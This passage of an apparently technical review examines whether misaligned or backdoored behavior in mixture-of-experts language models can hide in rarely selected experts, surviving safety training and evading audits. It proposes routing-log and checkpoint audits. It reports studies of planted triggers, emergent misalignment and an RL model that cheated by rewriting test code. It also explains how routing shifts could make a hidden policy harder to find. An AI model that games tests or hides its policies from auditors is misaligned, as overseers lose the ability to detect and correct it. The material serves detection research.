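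In a second model, with 254 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues localized and removed biology knowledge learned from Wikipedia. The method used 5 to 6 percent more computation. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. These models were small and dense, and masking began at the start of pretraining. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a similar method, in which data labels rather than a learned router determine which added modules training updates.

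Localization was much less complete in mixture-of-experts models that had already learned the knowledge. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added eight removable experts to every layer of three pretrained models. The new experts started as copies of experts that the router used more on hazardous text than on general text. In the next stage of training, attention stayed frozen, and training on hazardous text updated only the new experts and the routers. General text could not be routed to the new experts, and additional losses trained the routers to separate the two kinds of text.

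The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions with four answer options, where guessing would score 25 percent. The fourth column gives the fraction of the original model's above-guessing accuracy that remained after the new experts were removed.

| Model | Original accuracy | New experts removed | Above-chance accuracy left | After further unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 62.9% | 65% | 32.4% |
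| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 67% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 70.2% | 84% | 33.6% |

In Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered accuracy from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while removing the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9. But the models kept about two thirds or more of their above-chance accuracy without the new experts. Accuracy fell close to chance only after a separate unlearning step disrupted the remaining experts' processing of hazardous text. After both steps, MMLU scores were 4.0 to 5.6 points below the original models', with most of the decrease in biology and health subjects.

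When Jin and colleagues put the new experts back into the Qwen model after unlearning, accuracy rose from 32.4 to 80.8 percent. They conclude that these experts store the knowledge. But the model had scored 62.9 percent without them before unlearning, so other parts must also have held much of it. Putting the new experts back may partly restore access to that knowledge by diverting tokens from the experts that unlearning disrupted.

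Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, forced only the routing. Their method averages the router's probabilities over each labeled domain in a batch to get a distribution $\bar p_a$. It then adds a loss of

$$-\log\big(D_{\text{JS}}(\bar p_a \,\Vert\, \bar p_b) + \epsilon\big)$$

averaged over all pairs of domains, where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. This pushes different domains towards different experts. A 15-billion-parameter model trained with 49 topic labels averaged 36.65 on seven benchmarks, compared with 35.59 without the extra loss, and training was about 2 percent slower.

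Li and colleagues tested specialization by shuffling the router's rows in one layer at a time, which sent tokens to the wrong experts. This usually hurt the model more when it had been trained with the extra loss, especially in the fifth layer. The extra loss had made the experts less interchangeable, but the team didn't remove any experts, so the test doesn't show how much of a domain's knowledge they contained. Without the extra loss, English, Chinese and mathematics overlapped more in the experts they used. If domains this large and distinct don't separate cleanly by themselves, a narrow context is even less likely to. A context that made up one token in a million would have filled only about 12 sequences in the training run.

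The most direct evidence about misbehavior comes from Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They added two sets of neurons, called adapters, to every layer of Qwen3-8B, a dense model. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on arithmetic puzzles, where it could cheat by rewriting the test code. When a monitor caught one kind of cheating, they used that attempt to update only the first adapter. They updated only the second adapter on a separate coding task. With both adapters active, the model cheated on up to 38 percent of attempts. Removing the first adapter reduced all kinds of cheating to nearly zero, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect.

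Ward and colleagues also ran a control with the same adapters but let every attempt update both. After they removed the same adapter, the model still cheated on roughly 22 percent of attempts, so having a removable module isn't enough to make misbehavior collect there. Unlike an expert, an adapter runs on every token, so this control doesn't test whether a learned router would concentrate misbehavior.

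Ordinary training has no labels or gradient masks to confine a misaligned policy to one expert, and it usually updates attention too, so a policy learned in pretraining would probably be spread across much of the model. Concentration is more plausible for a behavior learned late in a fine-tuning run that freezes attention or updates only a few experts, especially if the router already sends the narrow context where the behavior appears to those experts. Knowing which parameters each stage of training updated would therefore help in judging a particular model.

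### Whether a rarely selected expert escapes correction

Even if the router never selects an expert during safety training, the training can still change when that expert runs and which hidden states it receives, by changing attention and the router. For example, *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning OLMoE on dialogue summaries substantially changed its routing on harmful instructions, especially in the upper layers.

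Safety training could make an expert that holds a hidden policy run more or less often on ordinary tokens. The expert in the earlier example runs on 90 percent of narrow-context tokens and one in 10,000 ordinary tokens, with normally distributed gaps between its score and the selection threshold. If safety training shifts these gaps by one standard deviation in the expert's favor, it will run on about one ordinary token in 300 and begin to receive gradient from them. An equal shift against the expert would reduce its rate on ordinary tokens to about one in 850,000, but it would still run on 61 percent of narrow-context tokens. The policy could therefore remain active while becoming harder to find.

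Safety training may also fail to correct an expert even when the router selects it. If the expert's output raises the loss, training changes the expert's parameters but also lowers its router score. The lower score reduces the expert's gate weight, and its gradient shrinks in proportion. Once the expert drops out of the top $k$, training stops correcting it, and much of the unwanted behavior may remain. Freezing the router makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because changes in earlier layers can also lower the score.

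Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, report this kind of shortcut for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They found that training all parameters could make a model safer by routing around the experts involved in jailbreaks, and that the gains collapsed when they restored the original routing. Some loss of safety might be expected even without a shortcut, because the retrained experts no longer match the original routing. They instead propose holding the routing fixed while training the experts that successful jailbreaks use most. To do this for a hidden policy, developers would first need examples of its narrow context.

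The experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that content already concentrated in particular experts can survive a lot of ordinary training. They fine-tuned all parameters of the Qwen model on 250 million tokens, with life-science data left out. Removing the added experts lowered accuracy on the biology questions by 48.4 points before this run and by 38.9 points after it. Localization wasn't completely stable, since accuracy without the added experts rose from 29.6 to 55.0 percent in Intern-S2 over the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning wasn't designed to suppress hazardous knowledge, so it shows only that the experts can retain their content when training isn't aimed at removing it.

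A developer can find the experts that safety training never reached by comparing the checkpoints from before and after it. If an expert receives no gradient, only weight decay changes its weights, so they all shrink by the same factor, apart from rounding and any momentum left over from earlier training. The developer doesn't need to guess the narrow context to make this comparison. An expert that changed only in this way may be harmless, but safety training can't have corrected anything inside it.

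## Cases in which refusal or misbehavior was traced to experts

Most attempts to trace a behavior to particular experts concern refusal, which means declining a harmful request. Developers want refusal, but it resembles a hidden policy in that the model does it only in certain contexts, learns it mostly in the last stages of training, and isn't told which experts to use for it. Refusal should be much easier to locate than a hidden policy, because researchers can write as many harmful requests as they need and count the refusals.

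### Refusal

*SAFEX* (2025) recorded which experts four models used on harmful requests and identified between 2 and 12 experts in each model as likely to control the response. It then measured the fraction of refusals that remained without these experts, shown in the last column below.

| Model | Identified experts | All routed experts | Refusal rate | Rate without them | Refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
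| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 76% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 76% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 72% |

The paper concludes that safety relies heavily on a small subset of experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.2 percent of the experts accounted for 22 points of refusal. But in every model, about three quarters of the refusals continued without the identified experts, so other experts or the attention weights must be able to produce them.

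Removing heavily used experts might also lower the refusal rate by damaging the model. This is less likely because removing 15 experts chosen with a less reliable count in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the rate by only 7 points. But the two sets of experts may have processed different numbers of tokens, so this isn't a matched control.

These experts were also among those selected most often for harmful requests, unlike the rarely selected expert in the hypothesis. The procedure didn't exclude experts that were selected just as often for harmless requests, and the overall pattern of expert use was similar for plain harmful requests and harmless ones.

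*SAFEX* also trained linear classifiers to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using the outputs of single experts. Classifiers built on experts that were often active on all kinds of harmful requests did better than classifiers built on five random experts nearby. This shows that the information passes through those experts, but not that they compute it, because the hidden state they receive may already contain the distinction.

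Other work links refusal to routing. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (2025) associates behaviors with particular experts in models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and describes alignment as concentrated in a subset of experts. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* presents a defense that keeps a model's routing on harmful requests close to what it was before fine-tuning. The defense reduced OLMoE's harmfulness score from 62.0 to 5.0. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from changes in routing, although constraining routing may also limit what else fine-tuning can change. *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that routing in safety-trained models depends more on a request's topic than on whether the model will refuse it.

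Unlike *SAFEX*, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* concludes that refusal in Mixtral is subtle and distributed. It compared expert use on 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts. An expert counted as specific to one group if its share of the layer's selections differed between the groups by at least 5 percentage points. If all experts in a layer were used equally, each would have a 12.5 percent share. Of the 256 experts, 216 were shared, 22 were used more for harmless prompts and 18 were used more for harmful ones. The author chose the threshold after looking at the data, and with only 10 prompts per group, some of the 40 specific experts probably reflect the topics of those prompts.

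The same analysis tested two sets of five experts, each on 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 without the first set and from 34 to 22 without the second. The first drop may be noise. Eighteen responses changed from refusal to compliance and eight changed the other way, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time if both directions were equally likely. For the second set the split was 15 to 3, and one at least that uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time under the same assumption. The intact model's two baselines also differed by 10 refusals, as much as the drop for the first set.

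The two papers differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Both tested the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral. One found that 72 percent of refusals remained after two experts were removed, and the other found that 58 or 65 percent remained after five were removed. Their baseline refusal rates, 71 percent and 24 to 34 percent, are so far apart that the prompts or the definition of refusal must have differed a lot. In both papers, removing the experts noticeably reduced refusals, but most remained.

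### A triggered behavior that depends on one expert

The study closest to the hypothesis is *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference. It is motivated by the concern that a trained model may have its own objective, appear aligned during training or monitoring, and act on that objective on other inputs. The experiment tests whether routing alone can make a model without such an objective show the same outward pattern, behaving well on ordinary inputs and differently when a trigger is present.

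The researchers froze the experts in OLMoE-1B-7B and fine-tuned only router parameters on contaminated data. The model then gave the target response on about 99.8 percent of inputs with the trigger, while its accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same. In each of the 16 layers, they identified the expert that the router favored on triggered inputs. Masking these 16 experts reduced the rate of target responses to about 23 percent on average over eight runs with different random seeds. Masking matched sets of other experts had little effect.

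How completely this removed the behavior depends on how often the target response appears without the trigger. If that base rate is $b$, the fraction of the trigger's effect that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.998 - 0.23}{0.998 - b}.$$

The share of the effect that depended on the masked experts is 77 percent if the base rate $b$ is zero, 86 percent if $b$ is 0.1, and 100 percent if $b$ is 0.23. If the target were one of four equally likely answers, for example, a rate of 0.23 would be slightly below chance. Without knowing $b$, we can conclude only that the share is at least 77 percent.

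The researchers traced most of the effect to a single expert in layer 2, both by masking one layer at a time and by intervening on the expert's output. This early location fits a trigger that is a particular string better than it fits a context such as "nobody will review this change", which a model probably can't recognize by layer 2.

The researchers also examined the model before contamination. The router already favored the same expert on triggered inputs, but the expert's output didn't yet affect the response. So training could use an existing route for the trigger instead of creating one. This makes the hypothesis somewhat more plausible, since the router may send a rare context to a particular expert before any misaligned behavior exists. But for the same reason, the router favoring an expert in some context is only weak evidence that the expert does anything harmful there.

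With the experts frozen, training could have made the existing route begin to affect the output in at least two ways. It may have raised the expert's gate weight on triggered inputs, which would strengthen a contribution the expert was already making. Or it may have changed the routers in later layers, so that tokens carrying the expert's output now go to experts that favor the target response. In the second case, the layer-2 expert would trigger the behavior, but later layers would produce most of it. Restoring the original router one layer at a time would help distinguish these possibilities.

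The result complicates the condition that the parameters behind a behavior lie in the expert. Swapping the layer-2 expert between the clean and contaminated models would change nothing, because its parameters are identical in both. The learned change is in the router, yet removing the expert mostly eliminates the behavior. Comparing each expert's weights before and after fine-tuning would not reveal this case, so an investigator should also compare the router matrices.

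This is limited evidence about a misaligned policy. The measurements used, a target rate and accuracy on clean inputs, suggest that the trained behavior was a short response on a task with correct answers, which is much simpler than a long deception. All eight runs used the same pretrained model, OLMoE, so their agreement shows that the result is reproducible in that model, but another model may not have a suitable route. The researchers also supplied the trigger and trained the response deliberately.

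*BadMoE* (2025) studied a backdoor planted in rarely selected experts. Removing those experts' contribution stopped the backdoor behavior, but forcing clean inputs through them did not produce it.

### Emergent misalignment and sparsity

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can also make it misaligned more broadly, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Nobody has to train the broad behavior directly, so it resembles a policy that developers didn't intend more closely than a trained trigger does.

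*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, examines whether sparse models are more or less prone to emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. They found that sparser models tended to show less emergent misalignment, and they suggest that sparsity could help contain it.

Three models are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even a perfect ordering in the predicted direction would arise by chance one time in six. The effect of sparsity is also hard to separate from that of size, because the models that select a smaller fraction of their experts use fewer parameters per token (about 13 billion in Mixtral, 3.6 billion in gpt-oss-20b and 3.3 billion in Qwen3-30B-A3B). The models also come from different developers with different safety training.

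In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide evidence against the idea that sparsity prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two random seeds each. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. One opening was about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

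Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned if the version trained on insecure code was significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. Five models met this criterion with at least one seed. The table shows how much worse they were, and asterisks mark significant differences.

| Model | Experts selected | Total parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
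| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 of 256 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 8 of 256 | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 8 of 128 | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only two models showed a consistent effect, and both are large mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3.1, which showed the largest effect, selects just 3.1 percent of its routed experts. Total size correlated with the effect across the open models and GPT-4o (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. The two Qwen models fit this view, because they select the same fraction of experts but the larger one showed a more consistent effect. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller model is a base model without the usual post-training.

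Their data can't show whether a dense model of the same size would do better or worse, because the largest dense open model they tested has 70 billion parameters and every open model above 200 billion was a mixture of experts. But the results show that a sparse model can become broadly misaligned after narrow training, so any containment from sparsity is incomplete.

A low rate of emergent misalignment may also be less reassuring than it looks, because it measures only whether misbehavior spreads to unrelated questions. A sparse model that learns to write insecure code but behaves well everywhere else would score well, yet a general test suite could more easily miss its misbehavior because it occurs in a narrower context. Such containment would make the hypothesis more plausible.

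These behavioral comparisons don't reveal which experts are responsible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained small adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, so the change could be in attention or in the experts. The workshop paper also fine-tuned specific experts on misaligned data. Such experiments can show whether an expert is able to cause misalignment, but because the experimenter picks the expert, they can't show where ordinary training would put the behavior.

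The timing of emergent misalignment might help locate it. After 8 of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the insecure-code skill with both seeds, but it didn't yet show significant emergent misalignment. Changes to the experts after step 8 are therefore more likely to have caused the broad misbehavior than earlier changes. Swapping experts between the step-8 and step-40 checkpoints could test whether a small set of them is responsible.

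### Sparse weights shared across kinds of harm

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for individual weights instead of experts. Their main tests used dense Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each weight $w$, they computed

$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on a harmful response. Setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by about $-I(w)$, so a strongly negative value marks a weight that helps to produce the response. They left out weights that were also important for harmless tasks and set the remaining high-ranking ones to zero.

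Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful output, even under conditions designed to elicit it. Most benchmark scores changed little, although instruction following got somewhat worse. Removing a random set of weights with similar magnitudes didn't have the same effect.

Different kinds of harm share much of this mechanism. Altering weights identified from malware examples alone also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the dangers, so the weights seem to matter more for producing harmful text than for understanding it.

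In a separate test for emergent misalignment, Orgad and colleagues removed a small set of weights and then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. The model still learned the narrow behavior but showed less misalignment elsewhere. Removing weights identified from one of these subjects often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Removing the weights for harmful responses did not reduce emergent misalignment, so the two seem to depend on different weights.

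A behavior this compact is small enough to fit in one expert, but it could also be spread over many. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.001 percent of the parameters is about 305,000 weights, or 6.5 percent of a single expert. Spread evenly over all 6,144 experts, the same weights would come to about 50 per expert. Both arrangements are equally sparse by this measure, but only the single-expert arrangement could satisfy the conditions for isolation. In the dense models, the weights behind harmful responses were spread over more layers than those behind refusal. If a mixture-of-experts model were similar, the behavior would involve at least several experts.

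Sharing weights across subjects also makes a misaligned policy less likely to be confined to a narrow context. An expert that helps to write malware, hate speech and instructions for violence has to run in all those contexts, so ordinary safety tests would activate it. A rarely selected expert could still trigger a hidden policy that relies on shared weights to write the harmful text. But some deception would not need those shared weights, since a misleading progress report may contain nothing that looks harmful.

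Training may concentrate a behavior in a separable set of weights even when its objective does not call for this. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights behind harmful responses were easier to separate from the rest in models with safety training. In successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a dense model, the separation strengthened once training began to reward preferred responses over rejected ones. However, this result concerns weights rather than experts, and it involves a behavior that safety training targets directly, whereas training may never evoke a hidden policy.

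### How the cases compare with the four conditions

The table sets the three cases with the most direct evidence against the four conditions for isolation.

| Behavior | Selected mainly in its context | Parameters in the expert | Removal ends it | Selection elsewhere produces it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Probably not | Untested | About a quarter of refusals | Untested | *SAFEX* |
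| Triggered response in OLMoE | Favored on triggered inputs | Learned change is in the router | At least 77% of the effect | Not established | *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment* |
| Planted backdoor | Rarely selected overall | By design | Yes | No | *BadMoE* |

None of the three cases meets all four conditions. The planted backdoor comes closest and fails only on sufficiency, because passing clean inputs through its experts doesn't produce the behavior. Those experts may depend on something in the hidden state that only the trigger supplies. If a deliberately planted behavior fails this test, a policy that arose by itself would probably fail it too.

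No study described here found a misaligned policy that nobody had planted and that depended on rarely selected experts. Several found some of these features. Developers didn't choose the experts that refusal came to depend on, but refusal is an intended behavior and most of it lies outside those experts. The route in OLMoE existed before anyone used it, but it had no effect on the output. Emergent misalignment arises without direct training on the broad behavior, but its location in a mixture-of-experts model is unknown.

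Liang and colleagues reported that safety training routes around the experts behind successful jailbreaks instead of repairing them. This is the closest case to a failure that researchers did not plant, but complying with a jailbreak means doing what a user asks, so it is not evidence that the model has aims of its own or hides them.

All these studies examined a behavior that the researchers already knew how to evoke. None searched for behaviors that appear in unknown contexts, so their failure to find a policy that nobody had planted is only weak evidence that none exists.

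## Finding a suspect expert when the context is unknown

Someone auditing a new model usually has no trigger and no example of misbehavior to start from, and there may be none to find. They can still use routing logs, and a developer also has checkpoints from earlier in training. The following audit uses both to narrow thousands of experts down to a few that deserve causal tests:

1. Run a broad corpus through the model and log how often each expert runs and how much it contributes.
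2. Compare routing on pairs of inputs that differ only in a suspected cue.
3. Compare each expert before and after every stage of training.
4. Read what the remaining suspects respond to.

### Logging every expert

The corpus should resemble the model's intended use, with conversations, code, several languages and transcripts of agents using tools. The model should generate text as well as process the corpus. For every expert, the auditor records its traffic share and the length of its contribution, $g_i\lVert E_i(h)\rVert$, and keeps separate totals for each document.

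An expert's use can vary widely between documents even when the totals across all documents look even. *MoE-Beyond* (2025) counted selections in one layer over 122 conversation prompts and found that every expert received between 800 and 1,400. On a single prompt, however, most of the selections went to about six experts.

The auditor lists as suspects the experts that the router rarely selects in any document and those whose use jumps in a few documents. The threshold for counting a jump as suspicious must be strict, because 6,144 experts and 10,000 documents give 61 million comparisons, and a one-in-a-million fluctuation would turn up about 61 times by chance. The auditor should keep only jumps that recur on new, similar documents.

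Most experts on this list will probably be harmless. *HELLoRA* (2026) reports that, on a single task, the two most used of Mixtral's eight experts typically receive more than half of a layer's selections, and that the most used experts change with the task. An expert may therefore appear rarely used only because the corpus contains little of the text it usually processes. Pruning experiments by He and colleagues also showed that rarely used experts can hold ordinary knowledge.

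A negative result is more informative than a positive one. An expert that regularly processes and contributes to ordinary text isn't reserved for a rare context, and the auditor can establish this without seeing that context. But the expert could still contain a misaligned policy alongside its ordinary functions.

### Why selection counts are weak evidence

A traffic log can overstate how active an expert is, because a selected expert may contribute almost nothing. Suppose the router selects an expert on 12.5 percent of tokens, but the expert contributes more than a tenth of the layer's typical contribution on only one token in 100,000. This expert counts as rarely active for the audit and belongs on the list.

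The lengths are comparable only within a layer. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) removed single experts from OLMoE and measured how far the layer's output moved. The average distance was 0.0041 in the first layer and 0.1697 in the last, so one threshold for the whole model would mostly pick out experts in the later layers.

Even a large contribution doesn't show that an expert matters to the model's output. Engmann and colleagues tested whether four summary statistics, including traffic share and activation norm, predict the effect of removing an expert. At each of 200 token positions per layer, they ranked the selected experts by one statistic, then compared how much the loss rose when they removed only the highest-ranked expert and when they removed only the lowest-ranked one. They tested 60 combinations of statistic and layer, using five layers in each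 of three models. After correction for multiple tests, removing the highest-ranked expert didn't raise the loss reliably more in any combination, and every average difference was below 0.23 standard deviations.

That experiment used Wikipedia text and ordinary prediction loss, so it doesn't directly test rare behaviors and could have missed small effects. Still, it gives good reason to treat traffic and output size as ways to sort experts for further testing. Different measures can also pick out different experts. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, none of the experts most associated with harmful prompts by activation were among those most associated with them by gradient.

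### Exclusive and shared experts

If only the misaligned policy uses an expert, that expert is idle on ordinary text, and an auditor can spot it by its low traffic. If the policy shares an expert with ordinary work, the expert's traffic looks normal, because the narrow context adds only a few tokens per million to what it processes. The auditor then has to find the expert by what it does in particular contexts. Load balancing makes sharing more likely, so a log with no unusually low traffic rules out only the less likely case, in which the misaligned policy has an expert to itself.

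One way to examine a shared expert is to log its neurons separately. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measure the importance of neuron $j$ in expert $i$ over a set of tokens as

$$I_{ij} = \lVert v_{ij}\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t \big(g_i(t)\,a_{ij}(t)\big)^2},$$

where $a_{ij}(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$ and $v_{ij}$ is the vector through which it writes to the hidden state. In each layer of six models, they took the 6.25 percent of neurons with the highest importance for a domain such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent. The overlap within a domain was also higher than the choice of experts alone would produce. A busy expert therefore uses partly different neurons for different kinds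 of text, and a log of neurons can show a change that a log of experts would miss.

This finer search produces many more false alarms. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million expert neurons, and many of them are probably inactive on most text for harmless reasons. Zhou and colleagues also compared common domains, using 64 documents per sample, whereas an auditor may have no example of the narrow context.

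### How much text is enough

Suppose a context accounts for one token in ten million, and the auditor draws ten million tokens independently at random. The chance that at least one comes from the context is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-7}\right)^{10^7}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 0.63 .$$

Raising this chance to 95 percent takes about 30 million tokens. The same calculation gives a bound when the auditor sees no occurrence in $n$ tokens. If the true frequency is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

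$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so with 95 percent confidence the frequency is at most about $3/n$. For ten million tokens, that is three in ten million.

An auditor can't count occurrences of a context they can't recognize, so in practice the bound is most useful for the expert selections recorded in the log. If the router never selects an expert in $n$ random tokens of some kind of text, that expert's share of traffic on that kind of text is below about $3/n$. For the claim to cover all 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B at once, the bound has to be about $12/n$.

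Both results assume independent tokens, but real contexts fill whole conversations. Suppose every transcript has 1,000 tokens and the context, when present, covers all of them. Ten million tokens then make up only 10,000 transcripts, and the chance of including the context falls from 63 percent to 0.1 percent. The bound also weakens to three in 10,000 transcripts. Many short samples from different sources therefore cover more contexts than a few long ones, although short samples may cut off evidence that builds up slowly.

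A random corpus may also contain no example of the context, in which case sampling more tokens from it won't help. The bound applies only to the source that the auditor sampled, and web text contains few examples of an AI agent holding real credentials and learning that its reviewer is away. The cue might be an internal project name or a date after the corpus ends, or it might arise only from the model's own earlier actions.

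When the triggering context is unknown, the auditor has to create it. One way is to guess a cue and write pairs of prompts with and without it. The other is to try to elicit the behavior, for instance by running the model as an agent in many simulated workplaces with different supervision, tools and incentives. The routing log can guide this search much as a coverage report guides software testing. Inputs that reach an otherwise idle expert are worth keeping and varying, even if the model's answers look harmless.

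### Comparing paired inputs

Each pair should differ only in the suspected cue, such as whether a settings file requires human approval. For every expert, the auditor computes

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{selected}\mid\text{cue}) - P(\text{selected}\mid\text{no cue}),$$

and makes the same comparison for the length of its contribution. *Unveiling and Consulting Core Experts in Retrieval-Augmented MoE-based LLMs* (2024) used this difference in selection rates to find experts associated with contrasting sets of prompts. The subtraction removes experts that are equally busy in both sets.

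In a clear positive result, usage changes far more for a few experts than for the rest. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compared Swahili with English text in one layer and found that three experts were used much more on Swahili, while most others were used slightly less. The paper found this pattern in almost every comparison of a language or domain with English. It is unknown whether a subtle cue about oversight would produce such a clear separation.

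An auditor can shuffle the "cue" and "no cue" labels within pairs to see how large a difference arises by chance. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) used a similar control when looking for experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that the router selects more often during planning, reflection or conclusion than during the rest of the same dataset. Across six datasets, the lists of the ten experts most associated with a behavior had an average overlap of 0.511 (shared experts divided by all experts in either list). Randomly shuffling the behavior labels within each reasoning trace reduced the overlap to 0.202.

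The pairs also need to match in format. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice and free-response versions of the same subject shared 35 percent of their top neurons on average, compared with 61 to 67 percent for two samples in the same format. A second set of pairs should change an irrelevant detail, such as the project's name. If the same experts respond to that change, they aren't specific to the cue.

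Even a specific response shows only that routing reflects the cue, since a well-behaved agent should also act differently when a change needs approval. If there is no response, the auditor may have guessed the wrong cue, the cue may work only together with another, or attention and shared experts may handle it. The average selection rate may also hide a brief response. If an expert runs on one extra token in a 200-token reply, its rate rises by only half a percentage point. The auditor should also count the replies in which each expert is selected at least once.

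### Comparing checkpoints

The auditor can also compare the checkpoints from before and after each training stage, which doesn't require guessing the cue. The auditor runs the same text through both checkpoints, because if each wrote its own replies, their routing would differ partly because the words differed. The comparison covers each expert's selection rate and contribution, along with the weights of the experts, routers and attention.

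Some change is normal at every stage, so each expert should be compared with the others at the same stage. *DBES* (2026) reports that the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of the same Qwen3 models use their experts in clearly different ways. Zhou and colleagues measured change by ranking neurons by importance on the same text at successive checkpoints and correlating the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the ranking did not change.

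| Stage | OLMoE | Instella |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.972 | 0.853 |
| Later post-training stages | Above 0.997 | Above 0.997 |

These are medians over domains and layers, and Instella is another fully open model family. Most of the change in post-training came from supervised fine-tuning, so a large reorganization in one expert during a later stage would be unusual, but a layer-wide correlation can't rule it out. If training completely scrambled the ranks of all neurons in one of OLMoE's 64 experts, the layer's correlation would fall by only about 0.016. Reorganizing an expert that the ordinary test text rarely activates would lower the correlation even less, because its neurons would stay near the bottom of the ranking.

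Stable routing doesn't rule out an expert either. Zhou and colleagues selected 240 comparisons between successive OLMoE pretraining checkpoints in which at most 5 percent of the routing load moved but the neuron ranking changed substantially. On new text, 209 met both criteria again. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) notes that when fine-tuning can change attention and expert weights, it may reduce the loss by changing what experts compute rather than which ones run.

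The auditor can test this directly by feeding the same hidden states to both versions of every expert, whether or not the router selected it:

$$D_i = \mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert E_i^{\text{after}}(h)-E_i^{\text{before}}(h)\rVert .$$

An unusually large $D_i$ in an expert with little traffic is a good reason to investigate that expert. A small value means only that the expert barely changed on those hidden states during that stage. It might respond differently to a hidden state from the narrow context, or it might have learned the policy earlier.

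If the two checkpoints behave differently on some inputs, the auditor can narrow the search further. *TEXAS* (2026) compares how much fine-tuning raises the use of chosen experts on problems the model newly solves with how much it raises their use on problems the model still fails. The same comparison works for unwanted changes. An expert whose use rose mainly on inputs where the model's behavior changed is a stronger suspect than one whose use rose on all inputs.

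### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can sometimes reveal what it learned, even when both are run on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact, giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and its original. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer hidden states across the texts. They then translated these average differences into related words. They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as it wrote, and it produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

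An investigating agent built on GPT-5 received these activation results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of the models. Without the activation results, an agent with 50 prompts did so in 39 percent. In three of the six models trained on harmful advice, the activation results alone reliably revealed misaligned training data or odd behavior.

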